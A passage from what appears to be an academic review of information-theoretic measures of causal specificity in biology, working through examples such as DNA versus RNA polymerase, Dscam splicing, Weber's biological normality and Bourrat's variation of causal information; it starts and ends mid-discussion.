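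If we remove the rod and set C by hand, U is still random, so the lamp is on half the time whether C is 0 or 1. One bit of uncertainty about the lamp remains at either setting, so the causal information gain is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. The mixture also has the lamp on half the time, so H_mix(E) is 1 bit and I(E; do(C)) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Removing the rod made a predictable lamp unpredictable, and the gain of −1 bit measures that loss. The zero means that someone who can't see U learns nothing about the lamp from the setting of C. Neither number reflects the complete control over the lamp that C would give someone who *could* see U.

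Simoes and colleagues proved in 2024 that the gain can be negative even without a confounder. Their model amounts to a lamp that stays off when its switch is down and is on half the time, at random, when the switch is up. Normally the switch is up 10% of the time, so the lamp is on 5% of the time and H_before(E) is 0.29 bits. (The paper prints 2.04 bits, which is impossible for a variable with two values, but the conclusion stands.) If an experimenter puts the switch up half the time, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the gain is −0.21 bits. The mutual causal information is positive, at 0.31 bits, because under these interventions the lamp is on a quarter of the time, which makes H_mix(E) 0.81 bits, and knowing the switch's position reduces this to an average of 0.5 bits.

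A cause can also have zero gain and still provide a lot of control. Suppose a coin-tossing machine has a lever that makes the coin land heads nine times in ten when it is on the left, and tails nine times in ten when it is on the right. If the lever is normally on the left, the uncertainty about the coin is 0.47 bits both before we intervene and after we set the lever to either side. The gain is zero, although moving the lever reverses the likely result. The mutual causal information is about 0.53 bits if we choose the two sides equally often.

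Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz stated that causation is equivalent to non-zero specificity. Simoes and colleagues disagreed because a real cause can have zero gain. They are right about the gain, but their objection doesn't apply to mutual causal information calculated from the mixture, which is zero exactly when every setting of C we might use leads to the same probabilities for E. Woodward's test for a cause also looks for a difference between two settings, so the measure and the test agree as long as they treat the background in the same way. With the staircase lamp, C counts as a cause if U is fixed as part of the background conditions, but it fails the test and scores zero if we average over U.

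Causal information gain and mutual causal information also differ when an intervention always sets X to the same value. In another example from the 2024 paper, X influences Y, and Y influences Z. X normally takes each of two values half the time. The first value leads at random to either of two values of Y, both of which lead to the same value of Z. The second leads to a third value of Y, which leads to a different value of Z. If X is always set to the first value, the causal information gain is 0.5 bits for Y and 1 bit for Z, so the gain can be larger for a more distant effect. The mutual causal information is zero for both, because a setting that never changes provides no information. In a chain like this one, mutual causal information can never be larger for Z than for Y, since X affects Z only through Y.

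Causal information gain suits someone who wants to make an outcome predictable, such as a cold-store manager who would be happy to keep the thermostat at one temperature. Specificity concerns whether different settings bring about different outcomes, so H_mix(E) is a better starting point for measuring it. Simoes and colleagues read the 2015 definition as starting from the entropy before any intervention. But Calcott and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the 2015 paper, describe a procedure that uses the mixture, in which we set the cause to different values, record the probabilities of the effects, and calculate the mutual information from the resulting joint distribution.

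### DNA and RNA polymerase

*Measuring Causal Specificity* applies the measure to a simple model of how a cell makes messenger RNA, to compare coding DNA with other factors. The smallest version of the model has only two causes, the DNA and RNA polymerase. The DNA has one of four equally likely sequences, each of which would produce a different RNA. The polymerase is present half the time, whatever the sequence is, and without it the cell makes no RNA.

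The effect therefore has five possible values. There is no RNA with probability ½, and each of the four RNA sequences has probability ½ × ¼ = ⅛. The entropy of the effect is

$$H(E) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose that we set the DNA to one of its four sequences. The cell now makes either the matching RNA or none at all, with equal probability, because we still don't know whether the polymerase is there. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and it would be the same for any other sequence. So

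$$I(E; do(\text{DNA})) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Suppose instead that we set the polymerase. If we remove it, we know that there will be no RNA, and no uncertainty remains. If we supply it, the cell makes one of four equally likely RNAs, which leaves 2 bits. We do each of these half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 bit, and

$$I(E; do(\text{polymerase})) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

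The scores are equal although the two causes determine quite different things. The DNA determines which RNA the cell will make if it makes any, and the polymerase determines whether it will make any. The choice of sequence provides 2 bits when the polymerase is present and none when it is absent, which averages to 1 bit. A radio with four stations and a power switch that is on half the time gives the same result, 1 bit for the dial and 1 bit for the switch.

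This tie is a problem because the dial and the switch were Woodward's standard example of a difference in specificity, and Waters had used specificity to explain why DNA stands out among the causes of RNA. A defender of the parity thesis could take the tie as a sign that the two causes are equal. Either the measure misses the difference Woodward and Waters meant, or the way we set up the calculation hides it, most likely through the assumption that the polymerase is missing half the time.

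## Which range of variation to count

DNA and RNA polymerase tied because we assumed that the polymerase is missing half the time. Suppose instead that it is present with probability p, and keep the four equally likely DNA sequences. The choice of sequence then provides its 2 bits only a fraction p of the time, and the polymerase's score is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. So

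$$I(E; do(\text{DNA})) = 2p, \qquad I(E; do(\text{polymerase})) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Probability that polymerase is present | Specificity of DNA | Specificity of polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The chemistry is the same in every row. In a healthy bacterium, which always has polymerase, p is 1 and the scores match Waters's claim that DNA accounts for all the differences among the cell's RNAs. If an antibiotic has blocked the enzyme in three-quarters of the cells, p is 0.25 and the enzyme scores higher than DNA, because the main difference among the cells is whether they make RNA.

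The tie also depends on allowing only four sequences. With 1,024 equally likely sequences, DNA scores 10p bits, or 5 bits when p is 0.5. The polymerase can't score more than 1 bit, because it is either present or absent, and it outscores DNA only when it is present less than about 0.27% of the time. So the measure does distinguish a cause with many possible states, like DNA, from one that is only on or off, like the polymerase, provided that many sequences are allowed and the polymerase is present reasonably often.

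When we measure the specificity of the polymerase, p is the intervention distribution, meaning how often we choose each setting. When we measure the specificity of DNA, p describes the background, and DNA has its own intervention distribution. If 97% of cells had one sequence and 1% had each of the other three, DNA would score only 0.24 bits even with polymerase always present, and if every cell had the same sequence, it would score zero.

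Knowing what each setting of C would do to E is enough to establish whether C causes E, but not how often each setting occurs. A cause therefore has no degree of specificity until someone chooses an intervention distribution.

Ferreira Ruiz disagrees. If turning the dial to a certain position would bring in a certain station, this remains true however unlikely anyone is to turn it there. She concludes that these probabilities matter to the information measure but not to specificity itself, and suspects that the measure fails to capture the concept. Woodward's condition INF doesn't mention frequencies. But even if we ignore frequencies, we still have to decide which settings count as possible. Suppose a dial has a hundred positions and a metal stop after the tenth. It offers ten stations or a hundred, depending on whether we consider removing the stop. Much of the argument about genes is over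 which variations to count as possible.

### Actual, possible and normal variation

Griffiths and colleagues considered three ranges of variation in 2015, and each one answers a different question about a cause.

One option is to use the actual frequencies of the cause's states in some population. The score then measures how much of the variation in the effect, in that population, goes with variation in the cause. Griffiths and colleagues took this idea from Waters's actual difference makers. By this standard, transfer RNA (tRNA), which hardly varies in living cells, scores close to zero for protein sequence. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, objects that such scores are so sensitive to the abundance of each state that we can hardly compare them across contexts. He also denies that they measure what Waters meant. Waters required many, but not all, of a cause's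 states to occur in the population, so states that don't occur there can still add to its specificity. The objection about context seems less serious, because someone who wants to know why these particular cells differ should expect a different answer for other cells.

Another option is to make every possible state of the cause equally likely. This is a natural way to turn INF into a number, and it measures how much control the cause would give an idealised agent who could set it to any state and had no preference among them. Such an agent could make any protein of a given length from a single messenger RNA, even one that contained only uracil, by swapping the cell's tRNAs after each amino acid joined the chain. tRNA would therefore be as specific as messenger RNA. Weber calls such possibilities mad and gerrymandered, and doubts that they are relevant to biology.

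Weber's own proposal, in a paper that circulated from 2013, is to count only the variation that *biologically normal* interventions could produce. The change such an intervention makes must be one that natural processes, such as mutation, could also bring about and that the organism could survive. He compares this to the way people choose causes in ordinary life. A student who failed a test would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she hadn't stayed out drinking the night before, but only the drinking is worth her attention. He thinks biologists mostly want to explain how organisms stay alive, so they attend to changes that living things undergo. A cause's specificity then depends on how much changes of that kind in the cause could alter its effect.

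Weber needs both conditions, natural occurrence and survival, to exclude tRNA. Changing a cell's tRNAs would alter nearly all its proteins and kill it. An agent could avoid this by changing only the few tRNA molecules about to be used on one protein, and removing them afterwards, but nothing in nature does that. The survival condition is also a problem for DNA, since some mutations are lethal. For these, Weber imagines that something else makes up for the lost function. A critic could make the same assumption for tRNA. Weber replies that a lethal mutation is much closer to normal functioning than a genetic code that changes at every step. That seems right, but it means that tRNA is excluded mainly by the natural occurrence condition.

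### Channel capacity

We could also avoid choosing a distribution by taking the highest score that any distribution gives:

$$\max_{p(do(C))} I(E; do(C)).$$

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, after Shannon's work on how much information a telephone line or other channel can carry. It is the most information that settings of C could carry about E.

Equal probabilities don't always reach this maximum. The radio dial on which five of the eight positions bring in the same station scored 1.55 bits with all positions equally likely. If a listener used those five positions less often, so that each of the four stations played a quarter of the time, the dial would score 2 bits, which is its capacity. If each setting of C has only one possible effect, the capacity is log₂ of the number of different effects that C can produce.

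As far as the main papers show, no one in the dispute over genes and splicing has proposed channel capacity by name, but Weber calculated one in his 2017 reply to Griffiths and colleagues. He considered a gene of 999 bases, which could specify a protein of 333 amino acids. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, there are 20³³³ possible proteins, and Weber assumed that all these proteins were equally likely. This gives 333 × log₂ 20, or about 1,439 bits (he prints 1,441.6). If all the DNA sequences without a stop codon were equally likely instead, the figure would be about 1,378 bits, because some amino acids have six codons and others only one.

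Using capacity would still have given DNA and polymerase equal values. If polymerase is present half the time, no mixture of the four DNA sequences yields more than 1 bit, and the polymerase's capacity is also 1 bit. The DNA's capacity rises to 2 bits only if we keep the polymerase present while we vary the DNA. Capacity doesn't settle the tRNA case either, because we still have to decide whether an agent may swap tRNAs partway through making a protein.

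### DNA and splicing

RNA polymerase is an easy opponent for DNA because it has so few states. Splicing is a harder one. Griffiths and colleagues modelled a cell in which DNA and splicing together determine the finished transcript. In the examples they worked out, the DNA variable D amounts to which gene the transcript comes from, and S is how the cell splices it. If nothing else affects the result, the uncertainty about the transcript E divides into two shares:

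$$H(E) = I(E; do(D)) + I(E; do(S) \mid D).$$

The last term is the information that the choice of splice variant adds once we know the gene. If there are G equally likely genes, each with V equally likely splice variants, DNA contributes log₂ G bits and splicing contributes log₂ V bits.

The extreme case is the fruit-fly gene *Dscam*, which encodes a protein on the surface of neurons that helps cells recognize each other. Its transcript contains four groups of alternative coding segments, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 members. The cell keeps one segment from each group, so there are 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 possible messenger RNAs. Griffiths and colleagues compared *Dscam* with its two human homologues and with a simplified family of vertebrate cell adhesion genes.

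| Case | Genes | Variants per gene | DNA's share | Splicing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-fly *Dscam* | 1 | 38,016 | 0 bits | 15.2 bits |
| Human homologues | 2 | 3 | 1 bit | 1.6 bits |
| Cell adhesion family | 100 | 150 | 6.6 bits | 7.2 bits |

Splicing has the larger share in all three. DNA's share is zero in the fly because the chosen population is the neurons of one fly's brain, which all carry the same *Dscam* gene.

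These figures are uncertain because they assume that all splice variants are equally likely. Griffiths and colleagues wanted to measure actual variation but lacked data on how common each variant is. Weber points out that a few very common variants could lower the entropy substantially. For example, if one *Dscam* variant made up 90% of the transcripts and the rest were equally rare, splicing's share would fall from 15.2 bits to about 2, still more than DNA's share of zero. In the other two cases, the shares are close enough that using real frequencies could easily change which is larger.

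The result also depends on how we define the DNA variable. Ferreira Ruiz notes that it could be the single *Dscam* gene or the fly's entire genome. A fruit fly has about 14,000 protein-coding genes. If a transcript were equally likely to come from any of them, DNA's share would be 13.8 bits, and *Dscam*'s 38,016 variants would add only about 0.001 bits to splicing's share, because so few transcripts would come from that gene. It isn't obvious that the 13.8 bits should be attributed to DNA, since cells usually switch between genes without changing the DNA sequence.

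### Possible mutations against possible splicing

Weber claimed that DNA is far more specific than splicing over the range of biologically normal variation. Griffiths and colleagues suspected him of using a double standard by counting all the sequences DNA could have had but only the splicing variants that exist. They argued that splicing machinery also evolves, so its normal variation over evolutionary time must exceed the variation in any actual population. They asked for the same standard of relevance for genetic and non-genetic causes.

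In 2017, Weber accepted the demand and argued that splicing has no hidden variation to add. To measure the specificity of splicing for a gene, we have to keep the gene's first transcript fixed and vary only the machinery. That machinery recognises short signal sequences at the beginning and end of each intron and within it. The *Dscam* transcript is very unlikely to contain a second set of signals, so machinery that recognised different ones would probably stop splicing altogether instead of producing thousands of new variants. Evolution can also repeat, shuffle or invert a gene's coding segments, but those changes alter the transcript, so they count as variation in DNA rather than in splicing.

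Splicing enzymes sometimes mistakenly cut at a sequence that only resembles a normal signal, but Weber thinks these errors are too rare and too random to matter much. An imaginary splicing agent that switched to a different signal after every cut would produce an enormous variety of RNAs, but he excludes it for the same reason he excludes the agent who swaps tRNAs.

Weber then showed how little DNA variation he needs. Take a protein of 333 amino acids and let mutations change two of them. There are 333 × 332 / 2 pairs of places, and he allows 20 amino acids at each place, so

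$$\log_2\left(\frac{333 \times 332}{2} \times 20^2\right) \approx 24.4 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 15.2 bits for splicing in *Dscam*. Mutations could produce any of these variants within a few generations, he argues, so the comparison doesn't depend on evolutionary time.

Weber's count is too high for two *point* mutations, each of which changes one base. It allows 20 amino acids at each place, including the one already there, but a codon has only nine neighbours that differ from it by one base, so a point mutation can lead to at most nine other amino acids. Replacing 20² with 9² gives an upper limit of about 22.1 bits. Weber's conclusion still holds, and *Dscam* itself is about six times as long as his example, which would raise DNA's score further. But his conclusion depends on allowing two mutations. With only one amino acid changed, the 333-amino-acid protein has at most 333 × 19 =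 6,327 new variants, fewer than the 38,016 that splicing gives *Dscam*.

Weber's argument that splicing has nothing to add works well for wholesale changes to the splicing machinery but less well for small ones. In several human cancers, mutations in the splicing factor SF3B1 make cells cut many transcripts at places they would normally ignore, so a change in the machinery doesn't always stop splicing. Still, to match Weber's 24.4 bits, Griffiths and colleagues would have to show that changes a fly could survive would produce about 580 times as many *Dscam* variants as it has now, and nothing suggests that such changes would.

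The probabilities are a bigger problem for Weber. He uses them to decide which mutations are likely enough to include, but then treats every included variant as equally likely. Genes mostly pass from one generation to the next unchanged. If one copy in a thousand had two changed amino acids (a very generous figure for a few generations), and every such variant were equally common, DNA would score about 0.04 bits. In the fly's brain, by contrast, many splice variants occur all the time. Splicing therefore scores much higher than DNA in *Dscam* if we weight both causes by how often their states occur, and DNA scores higher only if we give rare variants the same weight as common ones.

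The two sides also want to explain different things. Griffiths and colleagues want to explain development, and so differences between the cells of one organism. Two neurons in the same brain have different *Dscam* proteins because they spliced the same transcript differently, and mutations that might have happened in the fly's grandparents have no bearing on that. Weber counts the versions of the gene that a few mutations could have produced in the recent ancestors of the cell or organism. These are relevant if we ask why this fly makes its particular set of *Dscam* proteins and not a slightly different set. To win the argument about development, Weber would have to show that biologists are asking this question even when they compare cells that share a genome. Griffiths and colleagues would have to show that biologists who single out DNA are usually explaining differences within one body,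 which is doubtful, since much of genetics is about differences between individuals.

Biologists who measure specificity may be asking a different question from either side. *Positional Information and the Measurement of Specificity*, published online in 2022, examines how they measure the information that gene expression carries about position in a developing embryo. They ask whether the specificity they have measured explains the pattern they are studying, not whether genes carry more information than other factors. In work like this, the phenomenon determines which variation matters, and biologists don't try to rank causes in general.

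### Counting biologically possible variants

In a later paper, *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes* (2017), Weber tries to do without both normality and bits. He concedes that biological normality is a difficult concept and replaces it with degrees of biological possibility. He starts from Daniel Dennett's idea of an imaginary library containing every genome that can be written with the four bases. A genome is more possible relative to another the easier it is to reach from that one. Maximilian Huber had made this precise by finding the easiest series of edits, such as mutations, that would turn one sequence into the other.

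Weber then counts the different values that cause and effect can take, provided that the mapping between them is close to one-to-one. He leaves out their probabilities because these are hard to estimate. He reports 22,111,200 proteins with two changed amino acids. (This figure is for a length of 333 amino acids. The 300 he mentions would give 17,940,000, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Making the same proteins by changing tRNAs would take at least four interventions per protein instead of two, because the tRNAs must be restored after each substitution so that the cell can read the rest of the message. Making them through splicing would require changing the machinery between one cut and the next. So at the level of possibility that allows two mutations, DNA and messenger RNA give the greatest variety.

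This proposal is clearer than biological normality, and it treats mad possibilities as possible but many edits away. It also makes the claim about DNA more modest, since Weber shows only that *some* levels of possibility favour DNA. With no edits, the fly has one *Dscam* gene and 38,016 splice variants, so splicing is the more specific cause.

The scale for comparing changes needs more work, though. Huber's method applies to strings of DNA, and Weber assumes without proof that it would also work for populations of tRNA and states of the splicing machinery. Comparing a mutation with a change to an enzyme requires a common scale. Weber mentions several possible scales, including the number of steps, the energy a change uses and its effect on fitness, but these might give different rankings. A defender of parity could reasonably ask for a scale chosen before anyone knew which cause it favoured.

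### Variation made in the laboratory

Waters and Weber both used tRNA as an example of variation that biologists ignore. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* argues that biologists no longer ignore it. The engineered tRNA from Peter Schultz's laboratory works inside living bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells, and different versions insert different artificial amino acids at the same stop codon. Because the stop codon is the same in each case, the choice of tRNA explains which artificial amino acid a protein contains.

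The paper requires that a cause singled out from others have some explanatory property they lack, and that biologists recognise that property as relevant to their work. Fine-grained influence can meet the first requirement. But the paper argues against restricting it to actual or natural variation, because biologists also care about artificial variation. For instance, they use altered versions of a jellyfish gene to make cells glow in different colours. Some of these versions have three or more changed amino acids, so even Weber's limit of two mutations wouldn't cover them. Researchers studying *Dscam* have also built artificial, chimeric variants of the protein to find out how the natural ones recognise each other.

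Weber partly answers this in a note to his paper on biologically normal interventions, which allows technical interventions as long as a natural process could have produced the same result. This includes much genetic engineering, where researchers make a change that mutation might have made. But the rule is hard to apply without saying how many mutations and how much time the natural process may take. Existing organisms are unlikely to evolve both the pathways for making artificial amino acids and the tRNAs to carry them on any relevant timescale. Engineered tRNA therefore meets Weber's survival condition but does not meet his condition of natural occurrence, which is the one the biotechnology argument targets.

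The argument refutes the general claim that biologists care only about natural variation. The paper proposes instead that each research programme determine which variation counts, provided that a variant works to some degree within a living thing. This requirement excludes the case of an agent who swaps tRNAs at every step, since nobody can do that in a cell.

It is less clear that biotechnology changes the *ranking* of causes. The paper suggests that both sides may have to revise their estimates, but it offers no new ones. Suppose a laboratory had 64 engineered tRNAs, each of which inserted a different amino acid at one site. Choosing among them would provide 6 bits, well below the 15.2 bits for splicing in *Dscam*. The same laboratory could also write almost any DNA sequence, so allowing artificial interventions would raise DNA's score as well, probably by much more. To overturn Weber's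 ranking, a critic would have to use the same rule to count the variants that researchers can now make through tRNA or splicing and those they can make through DNA.

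## One-to-one correspondence and the grain of description

The scores so far all measure fine-grained influence. Bourrat objects that mutual causal information doesn't capture Woodward's other notion, one-to-one specificity, and illustrates this with two strains of bacteria.

In one strain of bacteria, a gene has four possible versions, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In another strain, the gene has two versions, one of which gives resistance. If all versions are equally likely, setting the gene provides 1 bit of information about resistance in both strains. But if a researcher replaces a bacterium's version with a different one chosen at random, whether it is resistant always changes in the two-version strain. In the four-version strain, this changes only two times in three, because one of the three alternatives has the same effect as the original.

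To measure this difference, Bourrat uses the variation of causal information:

$$VI(E; do(C)) = H(E \mid do(C)) + H(C \mid E).$$

The first term, H(E | do(C)), already appears in mutual causal information and is above zero if a setting can have several effects. H(C | E) is the uncertainty about the setting that remains once we see the effect, and it is above zero if several settings can have the same effect. The sum is zero only if the mapping is one-to-one, so a *lower* sum means greater one-to-one specificity. In both strains, the version of the gene determines resistance, so H(E | do(C)) is zero. In the two-version strain, we can identify the version from resistance, so the score is 0. In the four-version strain, two versions remain possible, so the score is 1 bit.

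The variation of causal information tends to be larger for variables with more states. If we took two unlinked genes of the four-version kind together, the figure would be 2 bits, though the pair is no further from one-to-one than a single gene. Bourrat therefore divides by the joint entropy, which is the total uncertainty about the cause and the effect together:

$$NVI(E; do(C)) = \frac{VI(E; do(C))}{H(E, do(C))}.$$

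This normalised figure runs from 0 for a one-to-one mapping to 1 for a cause that makes no difference. The four-version strain scores 1/2 = 0.5 with either one gene or two, and the two-version strain scores 0.

A cause can score well on one measure and badly on the other. The hundred-position radio dial that sometimes slips to a neighbouring station has more mutual causal information than the reliable ten-position dial (5.72 bits against 3.32), but its normalised variation is also higher (0.24 against 0). Bourrat calls a cause highly specific if it has both high mutual causal information and low variation of causal information. He doesn't say how to weigh the two measures against each other, so his definition doesn't rank these two dials.

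### DNA and polymerase again

RNA polymerase and DNA each scored 1 bit in the model with four DNA sequences and a polymerase that is present half the time. Bourrat shows that they differ in one-to-one specificity, and that which of them ranks higher depends on the number of sequences.

With four sequences, setting either the DNA or the polymerase leaves an average of 1 bit of uncertainty about the RNA. Observing the RNA also leaves an average of 1 bit of uncertainty about the DNA, because half the time there is no RNA and all four sequences remain possible. For the DNA, these two uncertainties add up to 2 bits, which is 2/3 of the 3-bit joint entropy of DNA and RNA. The presence or absence of RNA always shows how we set the polymerase, so the sum for the polymerase is only 1 bit, which is 1/2 of its 2-bit joint entropy with the RNA.

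| Number of equally likely DNA sequences | Normalised variation for DNA | Normalised variation for polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The polymerase is closer to one-to-one than DNA when there are fewer than about 9.4 sequences, and DNA is closer when there are more. As the number of sequences grows, the figure for DNA approaches 0.5, while the figure for the polymerase approaches 1 because its "present" state can lead to a growing number of different RNAs.

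This reversal comes from the normalisation. Before we divide by the joint entropy, the variation of information is exactly 1 bit lower for the polymerase than for DNA, however many sequences there are. The ranking also depends on how often the polymerase is present. If it is present 90% of the time, DNA scores 0.27 and polymerase 0.79 with only four sequences. As the number of sequences grows, DNA's score approaches the fraction of the time the polymerase is absent, so the limit of 0.5 comes from assuming that it is absent half the time. Measuring one-to-one specificity therefore still requires choosing a range of variation.

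### Specificity and invariance

Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, who had worked on the 2015 measure, treated fine-grained influence as equivalent to invariance, which Weber had once identified with specificity. In *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, Bourrat (2021) argues that fine-grained influence and invariance are not equivalent, and compares two mappings from six equally likely settings of a cause.

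In one mapping, the six settings form three pairs, and each pair has its own effect. From any setting, four of the five possible changes alter the effect. The mutual causal information is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the other mapping, two settings each have their own effect, and the remaining four form two pairs. This gives four different effects and 1.92 bits, but the results of changing the setting are less uniform. All five changes alter the effect from an unpaired setting, while only four do from a paired one. Bourrat counts this mapping as less invariant, although it is more specific.

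To measure invariance, he calculates how much information each setting provides about its effect and takes the standard deviation across settings. In the mapping with three pairs, every setting provides 1.58 bits. In the other, the unpaired settings provide 2.58 bits and the paired ones 1.58. He then does the same for the effects and averages the two standard deviations, so a lower result means more invariance.

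Bourrat acknowledges that this reading of invariance is unusual and offers it as one interpretation among others. The two mappings are equally invariant in Woodward's sense, because both hold for all six settings. But they still differ in specificity, so the equivalence fails on that reading too.

### Choosing a grain

One-to-one specificity depends heavily on how finely we describe the cause. In the four-version strain, two versions of the gene give resistance and two don't. Suppose we group each pair together, so that the gene has only two states, "resistance version" and "other version", as in the two-version strain. Its normalised variation then falls from 0.5 to 0, although the bacteria haven't changed, while its mutual causal information stays at 1 bit.

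Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz proposed a rule for choosing the grain, which Bourrat discusses. Their rule is to group the states of the cause so that its entropy is as low as possible while its mutual causal information stays at the maximum. This means merging two states exactly when they have the same effect, or the same probabilities for each effect. For the four-version strain, this gives the two-state description.

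A similar idea appears in *causal feature learning*, a machine-learning method for finding the causes of some behaviour in very detailed data, such as the pixels of an image. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* uses it to define proportionality exactly. Suppose we describe a card's colour by its hue, from 0 to 360 degrees. Many hues count as red, but the pigeon that pecks at anything red would peck at all of them, so setting the card to "red" has what the paper calls a determinate intervention effect. Setting it to "brightly coloured" does not, because the pigeon would peck at a bright red card and ignore a bright green one. A cause variable is proportional if all its values have determinate effects and making it any coarser would lose that property. For the pigeon, that variable has two values, red and not red.

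This definition also handles a case that the information measures can't. Franklin-Hall asked why a variable with the values "red" and "not red" should be better than one with the values "scarlet" and "cyan". If each variable's two values are equally likely, both variables provide 1 bit about whether the pigeon pecks, and both have a normalised variation of 0. The paper answers that scarlet/cyan is a finer version of red/not red that covers only some of the possible colours. If red/not red has determinate effects on pecking, then scarlet/cyan must too, but the reverse doesn't follow, so the claim about red is more informative. That seems a good reason to prefer it, but it depends on first settling which possibilities are under discussion. The paper accepts that if the pigeon also pecks when tickled, and we include tickling among the possibilities, then "red or tickled" is more proportional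 than "red".

Most of this work fixes the effect and looks for a suitable description of the cause. *Mental Effects* (2024) takes up the reverse problem of how finely to describe the effects of a given cause.

Bourrat thinks the rule of Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz is on the right track but suits only a single experiment, a limitation they had noted themselves. Researchers usually want to compare experiments. In the two-version strain, setting the gene to its resistance version means making one particular change to the DNA. In the four-version strain under the merged description, it means making either of two changes, chosen at random. Comparing the strains would be misleading because these are different kinds of physical intervention. Bourrat therefore proposes choosing the grain that works best across the whole class of phenomena. He argues that in most strains, making one definite mutation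 will provide more information about the bacteria's traits than picking at random between two, so we should keep all four versions separate, even in the one strain where merging them would lose nothing.

The amendment makes Bourrat's comparison of the two strains possible, since both would score 0 under the original rule. But the result now depends on which class of phenomena we choose, and he admits that a case belongs to indefinitely many classes, which may call for different grains. A difference in some other effect would be a more concrete reason to keep the four versions apart. If the two resistance versions made the bacteria grow at different rates, for example, a study of growth would need to distinguish them, though a study of resistance could still merge them.

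### What merging does to information

Merging states can lower a cause's mutual causal information or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it, provided that we carry the probabilities over. Let M be the variable we get by merging some states of C. Carrying the probabilities over means that the probability of a merged state is the sum of its members' probabilities. Setting M to that state then means setting C to one of the members, chosen in proportion to their probabilities. It follows that

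$$I(E; do(C)) = I(E; do(M)) + I(E; do(C) \mid M).$$

The last term is the information about the effect that the exact state of C adds once we know the merged state. It is an average of mutual informations, none of which can be negative, so M can't provide more information about the effect than C. The term is zero if and only if the members of each merged state all have the same effect, so merging the two resistance versions, and separately the other two, loses nothing. If we merged each resistance version with a version that doesn't give resistance, the last term would be the full 1 bit, and the merged variable would provide no information about resistance.

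For this reason, a rule that only maximised information could never require a coarser description. The rule of Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz favours simpler descriptions by also minimising entropy, but only when choosing between descriptions that provide equal information. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, argue that this is too strict, because people often accept a small loss of information for a simpler description.

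Their example is smoking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of lung cancer is 1% for non-smokers, 15% for people who smoke one brand of cigarettes and 14% for people who smoke another. If half of a group don't smoke and a quarter smoke each brand, knowing whether someone smokes provides about 0.054 bits of information about cancer. Knowing the brand adds only about 0.00007 bits, but the rule would still make us distinguish the brands. A person who would give up smoking to avoid lung cancer has no use for that distinction.

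Woodward replied that he had mainly been thinking of cases in which a coarse description keeps practically all the information. For instance, temperature and pressure can replace the positions and momenta of all the molecules in a dilute gas if we only want to explain another thermodynamic quantity. He also wants proportionality to be independent of anyone's interests, which is hard to combine with allowing some loss of information, because someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable. The number of bits lost is a poor guide, since a rare but fatal outcome may contribute very little information.

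### An algorithm for the trade-off

Researchers in computer science have turned this trade-off into a calculation. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, start with a detailed cause X and an effect Y, and look for a simpler variable T that depends only on X. They choose T to minimise

$$I(X; T) - \beta\, I_c(Y \mid do(T)).$$

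The first term is the amount of detail about X that T keeps. The second contains the causal information gain, their earlier measure of how much control setting a variable gives over an effect. The user chooses β, which sets the weight of that control relative to simplicity. If β is zero, the best T keeps nothing. As β grows, T has to keep more of whatever in X affects Y.

Several states of X may correspond to one value of T, so there can be physically different ways to set T to that value. Simoes and colleagues therefore have to say how often an intervention on T would produce each of those states. They start by treating all states of X as equally likely, so the algorithm also depends on a choice of intervention distribution.

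They tested it on three small simulated systems. In the most complicated one, four positions in a mouse gene could each carry a mutation, which gives 16 combinations. A mutation at either of the first two positions had a small effect on body mass, and mutations at both had a much larger one. A mutation at the third position partly protected against that joint effect and otherwise did nothing. The fourth position had no effect. The 16 combinations therefore fell into four groups according to their effect on body mass. If all 16 were equally likely, describing the genes by group would reduce the entropy of the cause from 4 bits to 1.75 bits without loss of control.

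The algorithm had to find these groups from observational data in which mouse strain confounded the relationship between some of the mutations and body mass, although it was given the variable to adjust for. When Simoes and colleagues gave all the weight to control, it found the right groups in 95% of runs, compared with 98% and 100% on the two simpler systems. An older version of the method that uses ordinary mutual information failed when there was confounding. They judged each run by the variation of information between the learned variable and the correct one, which is zero if the two differ only in how they label the groups.

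With all the weight on control and the right number of groups, the method merges exactly those states that have the same effect, as causal feature learning does. With less weight on control, it can also merge states whose effects differ, which Kinney and Lombrozo want to allow. The method gives the best description for a chosen β, but it doesn't determine which β to choose.

### Higher-level causes

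Philosophers of mind are particularly interested in the grain of causes. If a mental state can occur through any of several brain states, they ask whether the mental state has causal powers of its own or whether the brain state alone causes what follows. Defenders of mental causes often appeal to proportionality, because describing the exact brain state may include detail that makes no difference to what happens next.

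Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, test this defence by dividing mutual causal information by three different entropies. Dividing by the entropy of the effect, H(E), gives the share of the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes, which they read as the cause's specificity, or causal power. Dividing by the entropy of the cause gives the share of the uncertainty about the cause that observing the effect would remove. Dividing by the joint entropy gives 1 − NVI, which they read as proportionality because it is high only if the cause leaves little uncertainty about the effect and has few states that make no difference to it.

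| Cause | Divided by entropy of effect | Divided by entropy of cause | Divided by joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene in the four-version strain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
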